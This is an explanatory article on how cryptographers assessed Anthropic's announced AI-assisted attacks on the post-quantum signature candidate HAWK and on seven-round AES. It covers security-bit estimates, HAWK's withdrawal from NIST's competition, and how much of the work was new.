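# How cryptographers judged Claude Mythos's results on HAWK and AES

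## The two results and how cryptographers measure an attack

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove where it came from. Cryptographers practise it on their own designs because a long run of failed attacks is their best evidence that a design is sound. On Tuesday 28 July 2026 (some coverage says Monday), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced two new attacks. Neither endangers a system in use. Anthropic credited both to Claude Mythos Preview, or Mythos, a model it had not put on general release. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos worked mostly without human intervention, and each result cost roughly $100,000.

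One of them weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was then a candidate in a competition that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs to choose new standards. The attack computes a usable secret key from a public key. Anthropic estimated that breaking HAWK-256, the smallest of the scheme's three sizes and only a practice target, would take 2^64 operations without the attack and 2^38 with it. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Straznickas and Weis report recovering the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on a single server. The attack still requires far too many operations to run against HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for use, but the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

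The other result concerns AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST adopted in 2001 and which now protects much of the world's data. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts data in ten rounds. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes an attack on a seven-round version. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, which dates from 2013. The speedup comes from an idea that Mythos named the Möbius Bridge, which removes one 256-way guess from the older attack. The new attack does not reach the full ten rounds, and it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 inputs chosen by the attacker, which is infeasible in practice.

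### Signatures, ciphers and public competitions

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a message and whether somebody has altered it since. The signer holds a secret key, which is needed to produce a valid signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. A web browser checks a signature this way whenever it opens a secure page. The scheme fails if an outsider can find the secret key or another key that works in its place. Cryptographers call this key recovery.

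A block cipher instead hides the content of a message from everyone except the people who share a secret key. It turns a block of fixed size (16 bytes in AES) into an unreadable block of the same size, and the key reverses the process. AES does this in repeated rounds. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed lookup table, the S-box, then moves the bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with key material. The last round leaves out the mixing. Each added round makes it harder to trace how the output relates to the input, so the number of rounds is a rough measure of the cipher's strength.

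No one can guarantee that schemes like these are secure. Cryptographers rely on enough people having tried for long enough to break them and failed, as Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains. NIST organises that effort by publishing candidate designs and inviting anyone to attack them before they are put into use. AES came out of one such competition. HAWK entered another, which began in September 2022. By then NIST had already picked signature schemes based on structured lattices (explained below) to standardise, and it wanted alternatives. According to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*, NIST was looking for other security assumptions, short signatures and fast verification.

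According to HAWK's website, the field shrank from 40 candidates in July 2023 to 14 in October 2024, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme left. In December 2025, Liu (2025) wrote on NIST's behalf to the pqc-forum, the public mailing list for this process, encouraging readers to attack the remaining schemes and look for errors in their security proofs. NIST's report on the second round (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026) then named HAWK as one of nine candidates to advance. Straznickas and Weis note that the report also asked for more analysis of the assumptions behind HAWK. Their attack, about ten weeks later, provided analysis that NIST had requested.

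### Lattices and the problem behind HAWK

A lattice is a regular grid of points. The corners of the squares on graph paper form a lattice in two dimensions, and cryptographers use the same idea in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They describe a lattice with a basis, a set of arrows from the origin whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid and no others. Any lattice in two or more dimensions has infinitely many bases. Some consist of short arrows at nearly right angles, which make it easy to find short paths between points. Others describe the same points with long arrows that point in almost the same direction, which are of little help in finding those paths.

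The shortest vector problem (SVP) asks for the shortest arrow from the origin to another lattice point. In two dimensions one can see the answer on graph paper, but in high dimensions the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the dimension, so each fixed increase in dimension multiplies the work. Attackers therefore avoid solving the problem directly in a large lattice. They use basis reduction, which *Recursive lattice reduction* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2023) describes as turning an approximate problem in many dimensions into an exact one in fewer. The dimension of the smaller problem, called the block size, largely determines how much computation the attack needs. The new attack on HAWK reduces the block size.

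HAWK's security depends on a less familiar problem, the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP). Someone rotates a lattice and describes the result with a basis that gives no hint of the rotation. An attacker who knows that the two lattices have the same shape must still find the transformation that carries one onto the other. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* presents HAWK as novel because it starts from a highly structured lattice and hides it, while other schemes rely on random mathematical structures. For HAWK-n, that lattice is the simple grid of all points with whole-number coordinates in 2n dimensions.

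*HAWK*, the designers' specification (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), defines the secret key as a basis B of this grid. The public key is the product Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B. Q records the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. To sign a message, the holder of B finds a short vector in a shifted copy of the grid, where the message determines the shift. Someone who has only Q can check the signature by measuring whether the vector is short enough, but has no efficient way to find such a vector. Key recovery means finding any B′ for which B′\*B′ = Q.

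In practice HAWK uses a structured version of the problem. The entries of B are polynomials with n coefficients each, so B is a two-by-two table instead of one with 2n rows and 2n columns. This structure makes the scheme compact, with a 1,024-byte public key and a 555-byte signature for HAWK-512. But it also gives the lattice extra symmetries, and until July it was an open question whether an attacker could exploit them.

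### Bits of security

Cryptographers express the work an attack requires as a power of two. If the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^64 operations, the scheme has 64 bits of security, and each bit it loses halves the attacker's work. The new attack on HAWK-256 takes 2^38 operations instead of the 2^64 previously estimated, according to Anthropic's figures. That is a loss of 26 bits, which reduces the work by a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations per second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of about 585 years.

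An "operation" in these estimates is an idealised unit, so the counts don't translate directly into running time. The real key recovery took a few hours on 96 processor cores. Straznickas and Weis estimate the work for a single SVP computation in two ways. The simpler formula, Core-SVP, gives 2^(0.292β), where β is the block size. The designers had calculated that an attack on HAWK-256 needs β = 211. The new attack needs β = 129, which lowers the estimate from about 2^62 to about 2^38. Under a more detailed model that counts logic gates, the estimate falls from 2^74 to 2^52.

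Neither pair starts at 2^64. That figure matches the designers' label for HAWK-256, whose strength Bos and colleagues estimated at "around 64 bits", and Anthropic appears to have compared it with a 2^38 that comes from the Core-SVP formula. The article *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out the mismatch and recommends citing the technical paper instead. When the same measure is used before and after the attack, the loss is 24 bits under Core-SVP and 22 bits in gates, or about 17 million and 4 million times less work per SVP computation. The factor of 67 million between 2^64 and 2^38 is therefore less exact than it looks, though HAWK-256 is badly weakened by any of these measures.

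An attack also needs many SVP computations. For HAWK-512, the designers multiplied 2^141 gates per computation by 2^9 computations to get a total of 2^150 gates. The new attack needs only 2^86 gates per computation, but Straznickas and Weis allow for about 2^22 computations because that is the number they have a proof for. Their total is therefore at most 2^108 gates. For HAWK-1024, the total falls from 2^288 to at most 2^182.

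### Time, data and memory

All of these figures measure time, meaning computing work. Cryptographers also measure how much data the attacker must collect from the victim, such as encrypted messages, and how much memory the attack needs for storage. The simplest attack on AES-128, trying every key, takes up to 2^128 encryptions but hardly any data or memory. Cleverer attacks usually save time by using more data and memory.

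The 2013 attack on seven-round AES by Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean illustrates the trade-off between time, data and memory. It takes the time of 2^99 encryptions, 2^105 chosen plaintexts and storage for 2^90 blocks. A chosen plaintext is an input that the attacker picks and has the victim encrypt under the unknown key. Cryptographers assume the attacker can do this because a cipher that resists such an attacker will also resist attackers with less access. The storage holds a table for a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker works out in advance which patterns the middle rounds can produce, then guesses parts of the key at both ends of the cipher and looks for a match in the table.

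Nasr and Carlini reduce the time to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on the counting method. This reduction of 7.6 to 9.7 bits is the source of the announcement's "200 to 800 times". The data requirement, already the largest of the three requirements, stays at 2^105. A victim encrypting a trillion blocks per second would need more than a trillion years to supply that much data.

The attack on HAWK needs no data beyond the public key, which by design anyone can have. Bos and colleagues estimate that the older attack on HAWK-512 needs more than 2^100 bits of memory, but the gate counts for both the old attack and the new one leave out the work of reading from memory. Because both counts omit it, the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but each probably understates the total work its attack would take.

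### What cryptographers mean by a "break"

People use the word "break" for three different kinds of result. The most serious is a practical break at full strength, in which an attacker uses existing hardware to defeat a scheme in the form its designers intended for use. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, another candidate in NIST's post-quantum process. Anthropic says the attack took an hour on a laptop, and Quanta Magazine reports that a later refinement cut the time to ten minutes for the low-security version and a couple of hours for the high-security one. Neither the HAWK result nor the AES result was of this kind. But the same day, Anthropic released a companion paper on CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, that paper contains practical attacks by AI models on two other designs at full strength, SpoC and KINDI. Neither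 design became a deployed standard.

An attack can also weaken a scheme without making it feasible to break, as happened with HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Their designers aimed for 128 and 256 bits of security, and the new attack brings both below those targets. Cryptographers who agree on these facts may still differ on whether HAWK is "broken", because one may mean that it no longer delivers the security its specification promised, while another may deny it because nobody can forge a HAWK-512 signature. Straznickas and Weis did recover working keys for HAWK-256, but the designers had deliberately made that version weak so that attackers could practise on it.

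Finally, there are academic attacks on versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. Specialists count seven-round AES-128 as broken once an attack takes less work than trying every key, even if the attack is still wildly impractical. By that standard it had been broken since 2010, when Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir found an attack that takes 2^116 time. Researchers use such results to measure the safety margin, which is the number of rounds the full cipher has beyond those they can attack. Mythos reduced the work an existing attack needs but did not extend it to another round, so by this measure the margin is still three rounds. Nasr and Carlini note that the best single-key attacks on all ten rounds save only about two bits of work over trying every key.

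*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* sorts failures differently, into programming errors, weaknesses in a design and practical breaks at full parameters, and it counts both of Anthropic's results as design weaknesses. This division is useful for someone deciding whether a software patch will help. A patch will not help here, because both attacks exploit the mathematics of the design. But the division groups HAWK, which fell short of its stated security, with AES, which did not, and much of what the cryptographers went on to say depends on that difference.

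### Who is judging

Anthropic has the most to gain if the results look important, because it developed the model, paid for the runs, employs the people who wrote both papers and sells access to its models. It has also supplied material that others can use to challenge its claims, including working code for the HAWK attack, and it concedes that the researchers who checked the AES result are not experts in cryptography.

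Léo Ducas, professor of mathematical cryptology at Leiden University and a member of the cryptology group at the Dutch research institute CWI, is one of HAWK's designers and devised the lattice-reduction algorithm that the attack runs. He might be inclined to play down the damage because the attack was on his own candidate, but few people are as well placed to say where the scheme failed.

Daan van Gent worked on attacking HAWK at the same institute with Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism, a symmetry of the lattice beyond the obvious ones, could halve the scheme's bits of security. Mythos supplied that symmetry, so when van Gent judges how large a step this was, he is also judging how much of the attack was already his.

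Cong Ling of Imperial College London, a competitor, co-wrote *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), which proposed an attack in June that would have been far more damaging. Its running time would have grown only polynomially with the size of the key, but one of the four unproved assumptions it relied on did not hold. Ling told the pqc-forum on 30 July that AI had outpaced his group on both this attack and an earlier line of work.

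Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University helped to find that fault. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how he used commercial AI models to implement the June attack and traced its failure to the fourth assumption. He has since used AI to recover keys in a public challenge for another family of encryption schemes. He therefore has a stake in AI-assisted cryptanalysis but not in Anthropic's product, and he openly criticizes closed American models. Daniel Apon, another pqc-forum participant, wrote there within hours of the announcement that he had independently checked the HAWK result. He did not help design HAWK or write Anthropic's papers.

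Matthew Green, a cryptographer, published his assessment the day after the announcement. He did not work on HAWK or on either of Anthropic's papers. He is also the least specialised of the group in lattices and block ciphers, and he warned readers that experts in those subjects would probably disagree with him on some points.

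## Significance of the HAWK result: weakened, broken or withdrawn

### What HAWK offered

Lattice schemes faced a stricter test than other entrants in NIST's signature competition. NIST had already chosen two, ML-DSA and Falcon. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) reports that NIST's call for new candidates required any further lattice scheme to show a large performance advantage. HAWK still advanced after an 18-month evaluation, and NIST published the results on 14 May 2026 in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

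HAWK's advantage was efficiency. Saarinen lists fast signing and verification, short signatures and no floating-point arithmetic, and notes that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon. The two schemes have keys and signatures of similar size, but signing with Falcon requires floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals used in scientific computing. Small devices often lack the hardware for this, processors can round differently, and programmers find it hard to stop the calculation's timing from leaking information about the secret key. HAWK needs only whole numbers, and *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) points out that this suits small devices. HAWK also relies on different assumptions from ML-DSA and Falcon, so it offered some insurance in case somebody broke those.

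HAWK can avoid floating-point numbers because the lattice it hides is the plain integer grid. According to slides by its co-designer Pulles, the signer uses the secret basis B to move the point determined by the message into that grid, then picks a random grid point near it, choosing each coordinate separately.

In a passage of NIST's report that Saarinen quotes, Alagic and colleagues gave two reasons for advancing HAWK: its performance is strong, and it "only needs integer arithmetic operations". Both reasons concern efficiency, so a version of HAWK that needed much larger keys would lose most of its case for standardisation, however secure it was.

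### Whether the attack halved HAWK's strength

Anthropic described the attack as "effectively cutting its key strength in half", and The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* repeated the claim. Cryptographers mean that the number of bits halves, so the attacker needs only the square root of the former work. A scheme that took 2^150 operations to break would take 2^75, whereas making a key twice as easy to find would remove only one bit. The claim goes back to van Gent and Pulles, who predicted this loss if an attacker knew a nontrivial automorphism.

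Straznickas and Weis give several estimates of their attack's effect, and the size of the loss depends on the estimate used. Each cell below gives the figures before and after the attack.

| Measure | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block size (dimension of the SVP computation) | 211 to 129 | 452 to 257 | 940 to 513 |
| Core-SVP cost of one computation | 2^62 to 2^38 | 2^132 to 2^75 | 2^274 to 2^150 |
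| Gates for one computation | 2^74 to 2^52 | 2^141 to 2^86 | 2^278 to 2^158 |
| Gates in total, with a proven limit on the number of computations | not given | 2^150 to 2^108 | 2^288 to 2^182 |
| Gates in total, heuristic estimate | not given | 2^150 to 2^81 | 2^288 to 2^147 |

The block size falls by 39% for HAWK-256, 43% for HAWK-512 and 45% for HAWK-1024. The reduction would approach 50% in still larger versions, because the old block size gets closer to n as n grows while the new one is n/2 + 1. Core-SVP multiplies the block size by a constant to get the number of bits, so its percentages are almost the same. The gate model also counts the work inside each elementary step. That work hardly shrinks with the dimension, so the number of bits falls by less, 39% for HAWK-512 and 43% for HAWK-1024.

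The totals with a proven limit show the smallest losses, 28% and 37%. These are the gate counts Anthropic announced, and they probably make the attack look weaker than it is. As with HAWK-512, the two totals for HAWK-1024 are based on different numbers of SVP computations. The old attack's total uses a lower bound of 2^10, while the new attack's uses an upper bound of 2^24. If both attacks needed only n computations, the new totals would be about 2^95 for HAWK-512 and 2^168 for HAWK-1024.

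Straznickas and Weis also estimated the attack's difficulty by the designers' own method, which predicts how lattice reduction usually behaves instead of proving a worst case. By this method, the new attack needs a block size of only 205 for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024. The gate counts fall from the designers' 2^150 and 2^288 to about 2^81 and 2^147, a loss of 46% and 49% of the bits. This is the fairest comparison because both sets of figures are heuristic, but it is less certain than the proven limit. Straznickas and Weis estimate the error from their simplified model at about ten in block size, or 2.4 bits, and they have not run the more detailed simulation that the designers used for the original scheme.

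"Half" summarizes the heuristic estimate well but exaggerates the proven one. It also does not fit the example in Anthropic's own post, where even a comparison of the mismatched figures 2^64 and 2^38 leaves HAWK-256 with 59% of its bits.

NIST defines its security levels by the work needed to search for an AES key. HAWK-512 was designed to meet level 1, which corresponds to AES-128 and which NIST's call for proposals puts at 2^143 gates. HAWK-1024 was designed to meet level 5, which corresponds to AES-256 and 2^272 gates. HAWK-256 had no target level. Before the attack, HAWK-512 exceeded its threshold by 7 bits and HAWK-1024 by 16. Now HAWK-512 falls short by at least 35 bits and HAWK-1024 by at least 90. The gate counts omit the work of reading from memory, which would have to add 35 bits to bring HAWK-512 back to level 1.

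HAWK-1024 still exceeds level 1, by 39 bits on the proven figure and by about 4 on the heuristic one. The largest version now offers roughly the protection that the designers promised for the middle one. This supports Anthropic's statement that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the original security. A smaller increase is not possible within the same design, because HAWK's ring requires n to be a power of two, and the next value after 512 is 1,024.

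### What ran and what is only an estimate

Straznickas and Weis ran the complete attack only on HAWK-256 and smaller test versions, so all the figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are calculations. With n = 16, 32, 64 and 128, their program recovered a key in 0.7 seconds, 1.4 seconds, 19 seconds and 8.6 minutes on a single processor core. For HAWK-256, The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Doubling n from 128 to 256 therefore increases the processor time about 2,500-fold.

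Every attempt on HAWK-256 succeeded. Two separate runs against the same public key produced two different secret keys, and HAWK's reference software accepted signatures made with either. The attack produces an equivalent 592-byte key but does not recover the 96-byte seed from which the owner generated the original. The released program accepts only HAWK-256 keys.

The program also differs from the method that Straznickas and Weis analysed in their proof. It uses heuristic lattice reduction instead of the proof's slower, guaranteed methods, and it takes two shortcuts near the end. It searched for short vectors in dimensions up to 118, which is below the proof's limit of 129 but above the block size of 92 that the heuristic model gives for HAWK-256. The program and the model organise the reduction differently, so 118 and 92 are not directly comparable, and the experiment does not show how much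 less computation than the proven limit an attack on the larger sizes would need.

Even by the lower estimate, an attack on HAWK-512 is far from practical. By the same heuristic method, breaking HAWK-256 takes about 2^51 gates and breaking HAWK-512 about 2^81, roughly a billion times more. If running time grew in proportion, the server that needs under four hours for HAWK-256 would need about 400,000 years for HAWK-512. The larger attack would also need far more memory.

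### From private disclosure to withdrawal

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and agreed with them on when to publish it. It also sent advance copies of its research to partners in the US government and industry. On 28 July, Weis announced the result on the pqc-forum, in a thread with the same title as the paper, "HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1".

The designers withdrew HAWK in that thread the next morning. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic audits, puts the interval at about 17 hours and rightly warns against reading it as the time the team took to judge the attack. The designers had had weeks to study it, unlike outsiders. When The Hacker News wrote the first version of its report on 29 July, it could find no sign of what the designers or NIST would do. Later that day it added the withdrawal, and NIST marked HAWK as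 withdrawn on its list. NIST had not rejected the scheme. The withdrawal left eight candidates, none of them lattice schemes.

According to The Hacker News, the designers confirmed in their notice that the attack approximately halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent key. This is more precise than Anthropic's "key strength" and agrees with the table above. The designers also said that the straightforward repairs would make HAWK uncompetitive, and named two: doubling the parameters and moving to higher-rank modules. A higher-rank version would replace the two-by-two table of polynomials with a larger one, so signers and verifiers would have more to store and compute.

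According to the published sizes, a HAWK-512 public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes, almost the same as the 1,563 bytes of Falcon's smaller version. Doubling to HAWK-1024 raises the total to 3,661 bytes, close to the 3,732 bytes of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard that NIST has already published. A user who wanted level 1 security from HAWK after the attack would therefore have sent about as much data as with ML-DSA-44, and more than twice as much as with Falcon. HAWK would still have had shorter signatures than ML-DSA and simpler arithmetic than Falcon, but NIST had asked for a large advantage.

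According to Qtonic Quantum, a participant in the thread made the same comparison between HAWK-1024 and ML-DSA-44. The company concludes that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack. That does not follow, because HAWK-1024 was a level 5 scheme until July and should have been compared with the level 5 version of ML-DSA, whose public key and signature take 7,219 bytes, about twice as many as HAWK-1024's. The comparison with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, became relevant only once the attack had reduced HAWK-1024's security towards that level.

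### Whether to call HAWK broken

Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, on 29 July that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security and that larger keys could in theory repair it. But he thought larger keys would make HAWK's existence "much harder to justify", since its whole purpose was to be more efficient than the alternatives. He thought HAWK would very likely not become a standard.

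Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, reached much the same position, though he had more reason than Green to play down the damage. He told Leiden University that HAWK was not completely broken, and that people could still use it securely but not efficiently enough to compete. The designers had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and knew that this carried a risk. "We went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods," he said. Neither man thinks that an attacker can forge signatures at the proposed sizes, or that HAWK should have become a standard in its submitted form.

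Some press coverage was blunter. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that the flaw had "rendered it broken". For HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, this is true only in the sense that both fall short of their advertised security. The wording also obscures why HAWK left the competition. HAWK-1024 was still far too hard for any attacker to break, and the designers could have resubmitted it as a level 1 scheme, but they withdrew because nobody would have had much reason to choose it.

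SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's earlier post-quantum process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it at full strength in 2022. Dustin Moody, a mathematician who helps lead NIST's effort, told Quanta Magazine that the attack "came out of the blue". HAWK's designers had more warning, since by Ducas's count three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

The new attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could always restore security by accepting a larger and slower scheme. Going from HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024 multiplies the proven limit on the attack's work by 2^74, or about 20 billion trillion. Larger keys could not have made SIKE secure, whose high-security version was also broken within hours.

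Research on isogenies, the maps between elliptic curves that SIKE relied on, continued after SIKE was broken. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* explains that the attack depended on extra information that SIKE's users exchanged, and did not solve the general isogeny problem. SQIsign, one of the eight schemes still in the signature competition, uses isogenies. Ducas hopes for something similar with lattice isomorphism. He says the pressure of standardisation has gone and researchers can now take the time to understand these ideas properly.

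### Why Falcon and ML-DSA are unaffected

Anthropic states that the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect other NIST signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Green agrees about Falcon, which relies on a different hard problem. Falcon and ML-DSA use polynomial rings of the same type as HAWK, with the same symmetry, but the symmetry alone is not enough for an attack. Straznickas and Weis also use two properties of HAWK's keys: the public key is the product Q = B\*B, and the determinant of B is 1.

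Falcon's public key is one secret polynomial divided by another, with each coefficient replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number. In ML-DSA, the owner multiplies a random table of polynomials by secret polynomials, adds small errors and publishes most of the result. Neither key contains a product like HAWK's Q that the attack could start from. The HAWK attack therefore does not work on Falcon or ML-DSA, though a different attack might.

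The attack matters for lattice isomorphism beyond HAWK. Ducas says that it exposed a weakness in HAWK's specific design and that the underlying mathematics has not failed. He is right about the mathematics, since nobody has shown the general problem to be easy, but other designs could share the weakness. HAWK uses a cyclotomic ring, and each ring in that family is identified by a whole number. Straznickas and Weis prove that the symmetry they need exists in every cyclotomic ring except those whose number is a power of an odd prime or twice such a power, and a few trivially small cases. They have proved their full result only for rings like HAWK's, where the number is a power of two. Based on early computations on small examples, they expect lattice reduction to benefit in many of the other rings.

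Before the withdrawal, *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* suggested moving HAWK to one of the exceptional rings as a possible repair. Straznickas and Weis estimate that a weaker form of the attack would still reduce the block size in those rings to about 72% of its former value. The standard basis vectors of those rings are also not at right angles, so the lattice would no longer be the plain grid that lets a HAWK signer treat each coordinate separately. HAWK would probably lose some of the simplicity for which NIST had chosen it.

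## Novelty of the HAWK result: known tools and a missing step

An attack can rule out a scheme without much new mathematics. Several cryptographers who took the HAWK result seriously thought it went only slightly beyond published work. Whether they were right depends on what counts as new, and it helps to distinguish three grades of novelty.

The highest grade of novelty is a new theory, meaning a new concept or method that researchers can use on other problems. An example is LLL, the lattice-reduction algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, which Mythos's attack still runs. The middle grade is a new link between known results. Most of the parts are already published, but someone has to see that they fit together and supply what is missing. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE was such a link, since it relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published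 in 1997. The lowest grade is better execution of a known method, such as the later refinement that sped up the SIKE attack. These grades do not measure how much damage an attack does, since a new link between known results was enough to break SIKE.

### The human work before Mythos

Ducas himself supplied one of the main tools. In 2023 he proved that an attacker who knows a lattice to be a rotated copy of the d-dimensional grid can find the rotation by solving SVP repeatedly in dimension d/2 + 1. HAWK-n hides a grid in 2n dimensions, so the attacker would have to solve SVP in dimension n + 1. For HAWK-512 that is 513, which is worse for an attacker than the block size of 452 that the designers had already allowed for. Straznickas and Weis therefore say that Ducas's result yields no attack by itself. In 2024 Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen extended the method to lattices that only resemble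 a grid. Nobody had a way to get from a HAWK public key to a smaller lattice on which the method would help.

Such a shortcut would have to come from HAWK's ring, the polynomial arithmetic that makes the scheme compact. In slides for a workshop in Bordeaux in June 2025, Pulles wrote that HAWK had "dodged two bullets" of this sort. One was a 2002 algorithm by Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo, which solves the structured lattice problem quickly when the secret is a one-by-one table, but HAWK's is two-by-two. The other was a series of attacks that do handle two-by-two tables, by Mureau and colleagues in 2024 and then by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* (2025). These attacks need a ring with a real embedding, meaning that one can replace the ring's generator with a real number and the arithmetic still holds. HAWK's ring has no real embedding, because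 its generator satisfies x^n = −1 with n even, and no real number does that. Van Woerden, who worked on the 2025 attack, is also one of HAWK's designers.

Chevignard and Mureau (2025) explained why the newer method does not carry over to HAWK. In the vulnerable rings, an attacker must list the ways of writing a known element q as a sum of two squares, and can always arrange for the list to be short. For HAWK the equation has four squares, x² + y² + z² + t² = q, and the list is probably far too long to search. Chevignard, Mureau and four colleagues had also translated HAWK's key recovery into a problem about quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Gentry and Szydlo's algorithm solves the ordinary version of that problem, but no one knew whether anything similar works for quaternions.

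A third line of work concerned symmetry. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and three colleagues found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. It contradicted an assumption in the designers' argument that nobody could forge signatures, but it did not reveal the secret key. The designers repaired the argument by adding the new symmetry to the list of "trivial" ones they assume every attacker knows.

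Van Gent and Pulles set out to test whether that list was now complete. Any reordering of a grid's coordinates, with any choice of signs, maps the grid onto itself, so the 1,024-dimensional lattice of HAWK-512 has 2^1024 × 1,024! symmetries, or about 10^2948. Only 2,048 of these are on the list of trivial ones. Someone who holds the secret basis B can write down any of the others, but nobody knew how to compute one from the public key alone. The open question was therefore whether an outsider could compute a nontrivial symmetry. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote and Green posted on his blog, is unclear on this point. It says nobody had settled whether HAWK's puzzles "actually contain a usable one", which is accurate only if "usable" means that an outsider can find it.

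Van Gent and Pulles proved that a single symmetry from outside the list leads to a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, and that a sufficiently short vector in this smaller lattice gives away the key. By the usual heuristics, lattice reduction then needs a block size of only n/2 + 1 for HAWK-n. (Their paper has n/4 + 1, because they use n for the full dimension of the lattice.)

They presented the theorem as evidence that new symmetries are hard to compute, not as an attack. They reasoned that a new symmetry would make key recovery much easier, and key recovery seemed hard. They conceded that key recovery might be easier than people assumed. Pulles's slides end with two possible worlds, one where somebody finds a symmetry and HAWK is insecure, and one where finding a symmetry is infeasible and HAWK is secure. Pulles presented the work again on 26 September 2025 at NIST's standardisation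 conference, where the organisers and rival teams could have heard about it.

NIST's report of May 2026 then pointed to the same area. In the passages that Straznickas and Weis quote, NIST noted that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's type of ring, and asked for more study of key recovery "within the specific structure of cyclotomic number fields". By then the literature contained a reduction method for grid-like lattices and a theorem on how useful a new symmetry would be, but not the symmetry itself.

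### What Mythos added

HAWK's ring has three symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice, and earlier attacks on this problem had used only one of them, complex conjugation. Mythos used another to build an n-dimensional lattice from the public key. The shortest vectors of this lattice give a symmetry that the designers had not listed, and methods by Ducas and by van Gent and Pulles then complete the attack.

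This is close to what van Gent and Pulles had described, but their theorem assumes that the attacker already has the symmetry, a difference the later comments mostly pass over. Mythos's attack has to find the symmetry, which is itself a shortest vector problem in dimension n/2 + 1. HAWK therefore belongs in neither of Pulles's two worlds. For HAWK-512, an outsider still cannot compute the symmetry in practice, but doing so would take far less computation than the designers thought key recovery would.

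The experiments on HAWK-256 support this. The search for the first short vectors took most of the running time and reached dimension 118. No later stage needed a block size above 24. Van Gent and Pulles had already written that they believed recovering the key to be, in practice, about as hard as finding a nontrivial symmetry.

The existing tools also needed some adaptation. The new lattice combines two grids at right angles, one with √2 times the spacing of the other, rather than forming a single plain grid. Ducas proved that his method makes steady progress, but his proof fails on such a lattice, so Straznickas and Weis replace it with one adapted from Bambury and Nguyen. They also work out exactly which smaller lattice van Gent and Pulles's construction produces in this case, which lets them replace a heuristic estimate with a proof.

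Judging how much of the attack is Mythos's own requires tracing each idea to its source. In their acknowledgements, Straznickas and Weis thank Thomas Pornin and the rest of the HAWK team for feedback on attributing parts of the attack, and add that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. The paper's division of credit is more trustworthy than a company's own account would be, because it draws on feedback from the people whose scheme the paper attacks.

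### Rival attempts in 2026

At least four other efforts came close to the same target within a few months. In a forum post of 30 July, which Saarinen reproduces, Ling described work that his group presented at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt 2026. The work halves the dimension of a shortest vector problem (SVP) over quaternions. Ling said this "potentially implies" that recovering a HAWK-n key reduces to SVP in dimension n for ideal lattices, which have more structure than most lattices. That is about the dimension Ducas's method already gave, and twice Mythos's, though the extra structure makes a direct comparison unreliable.

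Ling and three co-authors followed on 25 June with the polynomial-time attack that soon failed. Nelson and colleagues proposed to randomly disguise the same HAWK public key until they found a version that is unusually easy to solve. Five days later, after discussions with Apon and Saarinen, they acknowledged that their fourth assumption was not enough to make the search fast. They had undercounted a set of ideals by leaving out the fractional ones, "of which there are many". Other researchers had confirmed the other three assumptions by experiment.

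In the forum thread where Weis announced Anthropic's attack, Luo, lead author of the 2024 symmetry paper, disclosed another attack and credited it to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. The disclosed attack reduces key recovery to SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1. According to Qtonic Quantum, the draft describing it is dated 17 July, the attack takes a different mathematical approach, and a coding agent implemented it.

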